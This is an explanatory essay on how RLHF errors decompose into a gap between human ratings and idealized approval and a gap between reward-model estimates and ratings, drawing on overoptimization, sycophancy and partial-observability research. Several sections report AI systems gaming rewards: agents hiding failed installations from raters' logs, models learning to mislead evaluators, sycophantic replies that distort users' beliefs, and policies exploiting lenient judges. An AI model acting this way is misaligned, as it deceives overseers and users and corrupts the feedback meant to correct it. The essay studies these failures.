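# How the gap between idealized approval and human ratings combines with the gap between ratings and learned estimates

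## The three quantities and the two gaps between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training a language model to give answers that people like. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that the second predicts favourable judgements of its outputs. The method is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using RLHF for their chatbots.

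RLHF uses quick human ratings in place of what people would think if they knew more and had longer to decide, and then uses a model's predictions in place of those ratings. Either substitution can introduce error, and the second error is added to the first.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a common blood-pressure drug. The reply is fluent and reassuring, and it cites three studies. A rater who has only two minutes to judge it gives it 8 out of 10. A model trained on thousands of such ratings predicts a 9. Later, with more time, the same rater looks up the studies. One does not exist and another warns of kidney damage from this combination, so the rater would now give the reply a 3.

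The case is plausible. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-written health information for patients, lists among the main problems invented references and real references credited with things they do not contain. Still, in *But it sounded confident*, a study of how users judge medical advice from chatbots, participants often, though not always, recognized inaccurate advice as wrong. Ratings carry information about quality, but less than a careful check would.

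The three scores in the example have names:

- Idealized approval, U, is the judgement people would give with full information, enough time, careful reflection and no manipulation. Here it is 3.
- The human rating, H, is the score or choice that a real rater gives under ordinary limits. Here it is 8.
- The learned estimate, R, is a model's prediction of how good the output is. Here it is 9.

The rating gap is H minus U, or 5 points. The learning gap is R minus H, or 1 point. Developers can compute R quickly for any output and can pay raters to get H. They can never observe U directly, because it describes a judgement that nobody has made, but they can approximate it, for instance by giving experts unlimited time. The example follows a single rater, but fully informed people may disagree with one another, and then U depends on whose approval counts.

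### Where each gap enters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers written by people. The result is the starting policy, where "policy" means the model whose outputs the developers want to improve. The policy then generates two or more answers to each of many prompts.

Human raters read the answers and pick the best. Developers mostly ask for choices instead of scores because people are bad at scoring consistently. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that raters struggled to make fine distinctions with absolute numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful. The rating gap arises at this step because whatever the rater overlooks, misunderstands or has no time to look up affects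 the label, and no later step marks it as a mistake.

Next, developers fit a reward model, which assigns each answer a single number, the reward. Typically they take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs this number. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

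The learning gap arises because the reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, drawn from a limited range of answers, and has to extrapolate to everything else. But it is still trained to predict the raters' choices. If raters reliably prefer confident answers with impressive citations, a reward model that reproduces this preference has no learning gap on those answers, yet its estimates still differ from idealized approval by the full rating gap.

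Finally, developers train the policy to produce answers with high rewards, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization. They maximize the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting policy. This step changes the set of outputs without adding a new substitution. Both gaps may be small on the answers that raters originally compared but large on the answers that the trained policy produces, which are the only ones that reach users.

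Some methods rearrange these steps. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in the policy but still comes from the same human choices.

### Optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

The simplest way to optimize against a learned estimate is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training of the policy. A developer draws n answers from the starting policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad according to the reward. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2^n. That is half the time for one draw and less than once in a thousand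 for ten. Best-of-n is popular with researchers partly because they can adjust the strength of selection by changing n. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

A second measure of optimization pressure is the distance between the optimized policy and the starting one, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs sampled from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting policy. Identical policies have a distance of zero. For best-of-n, researchers commonly use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts n = 1,000 at about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms)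 and n = 60,000 at only about 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier work had assumed it was exact. In their two-output example, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is very improbable and n is not too large, which are reasonable assumptions for long text.

The last step of the pipeline also penalizes KL distance. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty partly to keep the policy within the range of outputs where the reward model's scores could be trusted. But KL distance is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that a policy can move far in directions that don't affect reward, or change its behaviour a lot through a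 small move in the right direction.

Optimization pressure matters because of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. In RLHF, a score that tracks quality among ordinary answers tracks it less well among answers selected for a high score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, describes four mechanisms behind this effect, drawn from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The regressional kind needs only an imperfect correlation. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones. In the extremal kind, selection goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. In the causal kind, the score depends on a feature that correlates with quality but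 doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, since informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. The adversarial kind requires a policy that actively manipulates the score.

All four can operate both between R and H and between H and U, but the damage they do varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is weak. When extreme errors are much more common, and the error distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures in language models, accordingly treats divergence between proxy and target as something to measure rather than an inevitable result of optimizing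 harder, which seems the right starting point here too.

### Why the gaps always add

The total error of the learned estimate, measured against idealized approval, is R − U. Adding and subtracting H gives

R − U = (R − H) + (H − U).

The total error equals the learning gap plus the rating gap by arithmetic, without any assumption about people or models. In the ibuprofen case, 9 − 3 = 1 + 5. The equation holds for each output and for the average over any set of outputs. Either gap can be negative, so the two can offset each other. If the reward model had predicted a 6, the learning gap would have been −2 and the total error 3, which is smaller than the rating gap of 5.

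The three quantities must share a scale, which RLHF does not provide automatically. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 100 points to every score would leave the fitted probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore fix a reference point, often by setting the starting policy's average reward to zero. The identity is then most useful when applied to gains. Suppose that after optimization R has risen by 6 points, H by 4 and U by 1. The learned estimate overstated the gain in ratings by 2 points, and ratings overstated the gain in idealized approval by 3, so the developer's learned estimate overstated the gain in idealized approval by 5.

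The identity cannot settle whether the gaps also multiply, because the same figures fit both descriptions. Ratings rose by two thirds of the promised gain (4 out of 6), and idealized approval rose by a quarter of the gain in ratings (1 out of 4), so idealized approval rose by one sixth of the promised gain, which is the product of the two fractions. The identity gives the total once both gaps are known, but it doesn't show what makes either one grow, whether the fractions hold steady under more pressure, or whether a larger learning gap shrinks or widens the rating gap.

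### Who separated the two gaps

Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Their labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which the team called worrisome. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Labelers could check for copying very quickly, and the team concluded that they had not rewarded the notion of quality they had in mind. More generally, they call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. Success on such a test shows that the model has fitted its raters, but not whether the raters capture what matters.

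The size of the rating gap in that case is debatable. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and by the researchers' own count, the copied summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news. A follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), also found that labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. When the researchers checked, they generally agreed with the labelers. Some of the apparent rater error may have been due to bad reference summaries.

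Stiennon and colleagues tried to narrow the rating gap by training labelers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%), but the researchers' judgement is only a stand-in for U. Elsewhere in the paper, they addressed the learning gap, noting that a reward model of limited capacity, trained on a narrow range of summaries, cannot represent labelers perfectly. They did not examine how the two gaps interact.

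Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learns from. In their limitations section, they describe a separate mismatch, between the labels and what people actually intend, and say that their setting leaves it out. Their setting could not include it, because a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters and its scores were correct by definition. Casper and colleagues later sorted the problems of RLHF into those of human feedback, of the reward model and of the policy. They argue that because the reward model learns from approval, a policy can exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively."

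*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest match to U, H and R. Its experiment separates an oracle reward, a human reward and a proxy reward used in training. The oracle reward usually comes from experts without time limits, the human reward from individuals with limited time, and the proxy reward from a model or rule that imitates the human reward and so inherits its weaknesses. The oracle reward is narrower than U because in the experiment it covers only whether an answer or a program is correct.

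The distinction has not become standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a single "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which is the total error with its sign reversed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that researchers commonly assume a ground-truth reward governs human preferences. Taken literally, this assumption sets the rating gap to zero. It is convenient for studying reward models, but results that depend on it concern only the learning gap.

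### Asking a model instead of people

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human raters and compares the answers. In a variant that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls direct-RLAIF, developers prompt a language model for a score during training, so they need no separate reward model. On three text-generation tasks, people preferred the results of AI feedback and human feedback at similar rates. Because people made these judgments, the finding is evidence about H and not about U.

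A developer could go further and target U directly by prompting the model to predict what people would endorse if they had checked the sources. R is then the prompted model's answer. The model may still predict human judgement inaccurately, and the judgements it learned from may still have been uninformed. Wang and colleagues describe the training target in such systems as one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. People also still write the prompts and principles, and they can overlook the same things when writing a principle that a hurried rater overlooks in an answer.

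## How human ratings depart from idealized approval

Human ratings depart from idealized approval in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Raters may lack the time or skill to judge an output. They may see only part of what the model did. They may favour outputs that sound confident or agree with them. Finally, an output can change what the rater believes or wants, and so help produce the approval it receives.

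### Too little time or skill

Checking a factual claim takes much longer than noticing whether a reply is fluent and on topic, so a rater in a hurry relies mostly on what is easy to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for this tendency in crowdworkers' judgements of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

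That result may have arisen because the crowdworkers cared more about getting an answer than about its accuracy, or because they missed the errors. The error marks also came from crowdworkers, and unreliable marks would make accuracy look less important than it was. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so difficulty in spotting errors probably contributed to the result.

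Raters also seem more likely to find other faults in a reply once they have decided it is bad. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge facts in absolute terms, and included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant, but their statements were no less true. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them.

Using more raters removes some of this error. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labelers agreed with researchers on about 73% of the comparisons that trained the reward model, where guessing would give 50%. On comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If labelers had erred independently and every comparison had been equally hard, the majority would have reached about 81%. The shortfall could mean that labelers shared some mistakes, that some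 comparisons were much harder than others, or that the researchers were sometimes wrong. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most raters make. The team usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

### Seeing only part of what happened

A person rating an AI agent often sees only a log or a final answer, not the actions behind it. More time to judge doesn't help if the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a competent rater who has stable preferences and whose only limitation is an incomplete view of what the agent did.

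Let s be what really happened, U(s) its true worth, and o the part that the rater sees. The rater forms beliefs B(s′ | o) about the courses of events s′ that could have produced o, and rates by expected worth:

H(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) U(s′).

Choices between two outputs then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with H in place of the reward. With unlimited data, a standard reward model would learn H up to a constant, so the only remaining gap would be the one between idealized approval and human ratings.

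In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping is worth 0, an openly reported failure −3 and a hidden failure −5. A rater who puts the chance of concealment at 10% values a log with no mention of the package at −0.5, far above the −3 for a log that shows the error. The rating gap on a hidden failure is then 4.5 points. The rater would prefer the log that shows the error only if they put the chance of concealment above 60%. In small simulations by Lang and colleagues, the trained agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

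Raters can also be too suspicious. Some installers print nothing when they succeed. A rater who takes a lack of output as a sign that the agent skipped the work will reward agents for producing long logs that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call hiding failures to gain better ratings "deceptive inflation" and sacrificing true worth to prove that work is good "overjustification". They proved that at least one must occur whenever the policy with the best ratings is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not get the best ratings, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. A policy's average rating minus its average true worth equals the average amount by which raters overestimate its outputs minus the average amount by which they underestimate them. This difference is larger for the best-rated policy than for the truly optimal one,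 because the best-rated policy has higher ratings and lower true worth. Raters must therefore overestimate its outputs more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate them less while true worth falls, which is overjustification.

A rater who knew exactly how often the agent concealed failures could adjust their ratings to be right on average, though they would still be wrong about individual logs. Lang and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic, and the adjustment would become inaccurate as training changed the agent's behaviour.

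Developers could instead try to correct for the rater's limited view afterwards, but this sometimes fails even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so developers can learn only an average value for the two cases from the ratings. In four toy tests, a learning method that took the rater's view into account found the best action three times, and the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. These results show what ratings can reward, but the theorem leaves open how often raters of real agents miss something important.

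### Confidence and agreement

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected ratings of 1,500 outputs. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Leaving aside refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common, crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive replies. The cautious tone led them to report more factual errors than they did in ordinary replies, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

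Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because good answers may sound more assertive. A rater with time to check each claim would rely less on tone, so this bias is partly due to haste.

Agreement can raise ratings even when there is no fact to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants read about a dispute from a Reddit forum, imagined being the person forum members had judged to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality,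 trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Many described the endorsing chatbots as objective or fair.

Some of that extra approval may be deserved. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not significantly higher for practical information. They may have accurately reported feeling supported. But when a developer collects only one score for quality, comfort and good advice both raise it, so a developer who treats the score as a measure of advice will overestimate how good the advice is.

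### When the output changes the rater

A confident tone can mislead raters without changing their standards, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the replies also changed participants' views of the dispute itself. On seven-point scales, participants who were endorsed were about 1 to 2 points more convinced that they were in the right than those who were criticized, and 0.5 to 1.3 points less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with 75% after criticism. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence.

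This makes the rating gap harder to detect. A participant who now feels blameless will think the reply that encouraged this feeling is accurate, and may well give it the same score a week later. The definition of idealized approval excludes manipulation because an output could otherwise earn approval by changing the standard people judge it by.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit endorsement. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot neither increased blame towards the other person nor reduced perspective-taking. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their findings are compatible. But part of the difference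 Cheng and colleagues observed could come from criticism making people more contrite rather than endorsement making them less so.

### Ratings now and judgements later

If people's immediate ratings matched their considered views, their later reactions should be consistent with those ratings. Two 2026 studies test this, one with real users and one with a randomized trial.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. Users gave a thumbs up to all three kinds more often than to conversations in general.

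Where conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, approval was well below average if users had adopted a moral judgement or acted in ways untrue to their own values, but above average if they had come to believe something false. A separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 included users who had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of such false beliefs, which most of them still held. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, and a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me".

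These data are limited because users chose which conversations to rate and each rating covered a whole conversation. The classifier also used expressions of regret as a sign, so low approval in those cases partly reflects how they were identified. Severe problems were also rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the December sample. Such conversations would barely affect an average rating gap among ordinary outputs, but they could matter more if developers selected for outputs that users approve of.

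The trial gives better evidence about cause and effect because Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.

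The difference is small, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers did not ask participants to re-rate their earlier conversations. Someone might accept slightly less satisfying friendships in return for a chatbot that made them feel understood. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another style to say it gave the most useful advice.

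### Whether idealized approval has a single value

The idea of a rating gap assumes that people would reach a single judgement after reflection, but there may be several they could reach. Someone who thinks first about loyalty and then about honesty may judge a friend's conduct differently from someone who considers them in the opposite order, and neither order is obviously right. People also start from different values. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues declined to define ideal behaviour for a model because it "will vary across individuals, contexts, and cultures". Even ruling out manipulation requires deciding where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and thoughtful people disagree about that.

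Reflection does sometimes lead people to agree. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement may therefore have come from details that one of them had overlooked, or some researchers may have deferred to their colleagues. They also shared an idea of what a good summary should do, and another team could have reached different verdicts through discussion.

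The rating gap is still meaningful despite this objection, because idealized approval can be a range. Any careful way of reflecting on the ibuprofen reply would consider the invented study and the warning about kidney damage. If the resulting scores ran from 2 to 4, a rating of 8 would be 4 to 6 points too high. For advice about a quarrel, reasonable verdicts might run from 3 to 8, so a rating of 7 could be too high or too low.

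So the objection matters little for errors caused by haste or missing evidence, and most when an output changes what someone wants. Suppose months of agreeable conversation lead a person to want less candour from friends. The person's earlier and later judgements may both be sincere and well informed, and more facts won't settle which should count. Someone has to choose between them, and the size of the rating gap depends on that choice.

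### What experiments use instead

Experiments replace idealized approval with something researchers can measure. The most objective option is an answer key, which works for mathematics problems, programs with tests and questions about a given text. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, but the key measures only correctness, not whether an answer was clear, relevant or worth having. Where no correct answer exists, researchers may use a consensus, as Cheng and colleagues did with the Reddit verdicts. Their results held when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline instead. Still, researchers who use such a consensus are correcting one set of ordinary human judgements with another.

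Experts without a time limit can assess qualities that an answer key leaves out, and they make fewer errors from haste or lack of skill. But they can be misled just as other raters are if they read the same incomplete log. They may also bring their own expectations. In the assertiveness experiment, the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis provided the expert labels, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that those labels were not strictly unbiased.

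Later regret has the advantage of coming from the person whose approval is in question, after some of the consequences are known. Its main weakness is that people regret only the mistakes they discover, so the users who kept their false beliefs would count as satisfied. Others may regret a decision but not return to the chatbot to mention it. People can also regret following sound advice that happened to turn out badly. Finally, regret reveals only outputs that people rated too highly and misses unwelcome advice that they would later have appreciated.

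These weaknesses affect the measured size of the rating gap. An experiment measures H − S, where S is the stand-in's score, and this equals (H − U) − (S − U). If an expert also overlooks the invented study in the ibuprofen reply but notices the kidney warning and gives the reply a 5, the measured gap is 3 points, although the true gap is 5. A stand-in that shares the raters' blind spots makes their ratings look better than they are. One that is too strict, such as an answer key that gives no credit for a useful partial answer, makes them look worse.

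## How learned estimates depart from human ratings

A model trained to predict raters' choices would get some wrong even if the raters never made a mistake. Developers can measure this learning gap directly by paying people to rate more outputs, which is partly why researchers know much more about it than about the rating gap.

### Fitting a reward model

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the answer y₁ that a rater chose and the answer y₀ that the rater rejected. The reward model gives every answer a score, r(x, y). In this notation, the Bradley–Terry probability P that a rater chooses y₁ is

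P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here σ is the logistic function and e is the base of natural logarithms. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log P over all comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, −log P is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, −log P is 2.13, so confident mistakes influence training most.

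The formula assumes that all raters' choices reflect a single scale of quality. If half the raters always prefer blunt answers and the other half always prefer gentle ones, the fitted scores for the two kinds of answer will be equal, as they would be if no rater had a preference. The model predicts the overall split correctly, but it predicts any individual rater's choices no better than chance.

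A more ordinary source of error is a shortage of data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. Later gains come slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

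A model of limited capacity also learns rough rules instead of the raters' real criteria. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main reward models was good at some subtle distinctions. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But when labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. In 42% of cases, the model scored a post's title below the same title written twice. A reward model one fifth its size made that mistake in only 15% of cases, so extra capacity doesn't remove all such rules.

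The remaining source of error is that optimization produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. This error is hard to isolate because optimized outputs can also be harder to compare. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labelers on 71% of pairs of summaries written by a small model without feedback training, and on 62% of pairs written by their best feedback-trained model. But the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 69% to 60%. Much of the reward model's drop may therefore have occurred because the better summaries were closer in quality.

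### Human preference rises, then falls

Unfamiliar outputs matter much more under strong optimization. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty for straying from the starting policy. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

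The most heavily optimized policy, at a KL distance of about 250, produced near-nonsense that the reward model scored highly. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unpaid share of the rent used almost the same phrases. The researchers noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist. These summaries are an extreme case, since the team's final policies had KL distances of 14 and 18.

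Any labeler could see that this text was bad, so human ratings fell along with quality, and a new round of ratings was enough to expose the failure. New ratings would not have revealed the problem if optimization had found outputs that fooled the labelers too.

Human labels were too expensive for mapping the curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded how the gold model's score changed, which measures only the gap between ratings and learned estimates.

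The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL distance, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that value, all the improvement has gone and the policy is no better than when it started. For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

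Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same distance, and the proxy overrated both by almost the same amount.

If random error in the proxy is normally distributed and unrelated to quality, it cannot explain the fall in gold score. Selecting on such a proxy partly favors errors that happen to raise the proxy score, but answers with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range that the proxy learned from, although heavy-tailed random error could also cause it.

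### What noisy labels add

Raters contradict each other and themselves. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and someone then flips a random quarter of the labels. A now wins 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the comparisons. That is still a majority, so a reward model trained on unlimited data would still rank A above B. But A's lead over an even split has halved, from 30 points to 15, and detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. With a fixed number of comparisons, noise therefore makes the reward model worse.

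Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that the source of the preference labels affects how far developers can optimize. They wanted to replace crowdworkers with prompted language models in research on human feedback. A single prompt to GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did (65% against 66%). But when the researchers optimized policies against reward models trained on human labels, people's preference for the policies rose and then fell, whereas policies optimized using GPT-4's labels kept improving by GPT-4's standard for as long as the optimization continued.

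GPT-4 was too consistent to reproduce the fall. Its individual labels differed from its majority verdict 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues reproduced the fall by using 13 different simulated annotators and flipping 25% of the labels at random. The flips alone seemed to be enough, though the fall was strongest with both.

The consistent labels also produced a better policy. People preferred its answers to those of a standard comparison model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels and 44% for the starting policy. The policy trained on real human labels reached 55%, so the human labels, though noisy, contained information about people's preferences that the GPT-4 labels lacked.

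Scores can also fall without noise in the labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answer with the higher gold score always won the comparison, yet the gold score eventually fell. Their proxies were smaller than the model that supplied the labels, and Gao and colleagues optimized harder, drawing up to 60,000 answers, compared with 1,024 for Dubois and colleagues. Noise probably makes the peak come earlier, and the policies trained on GPT-4's labels might also have declined with more optimization.

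### Why more data of the same kind is not enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more labels may not fix a reward model's errors, even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model that cannot represent the raters' preferences exactly must trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and training favours the kinds of answer that are common in the data. Those answers come from the starting policy. Once optimization has changed the policy, a different tradeoff would be better, but more comparisons between the old answers would not produce it. The argument depends on limited capacity, because a model that could match the raters everywhere would not face this tradeoff.

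Ackermann and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no new labels. They weight each old comparison by the probability of its two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy, then retrain the reward model. This gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy might plausibly give. In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model, used in place of human raters, scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 74% of the time after two corrections, compared with 63% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

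It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. They vary so widely that the researchers had to raise them to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of one million to about 1.01. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, while the full method reached 72%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any correction to the reward model. The explanation of why reward models become inaccurate does not depend on how well this remedy works.

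A more direct remedy is to collect new ratings of the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay constant across rounds, and did not test the prediction.

### Judges that follow a rubric

By 2026, many developers were replacing the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the standard explicit, but a model still has to apply it, and a policy can learn to produce answers that the model accepts when it shouldn't.

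In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate set of questions. Both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. On the medical test, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

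No human rated these answers, so the results show a gap between two models' scores. The stronger judge may also be wrong, and since both judges applied the same rubric, neither would penalize a fault the rubric left out. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose, but they concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. Still, the answers had clearly deteriorated. Late in training, every answer on the science test ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

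The training judge's mistakes almost all favoured the policy. It often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but the reverse happened at most 3.1% of the time. Optimization tends to produce this pattern even if a judge starts out equally likely to be too harsh or too lenient, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earns undeserved credit.

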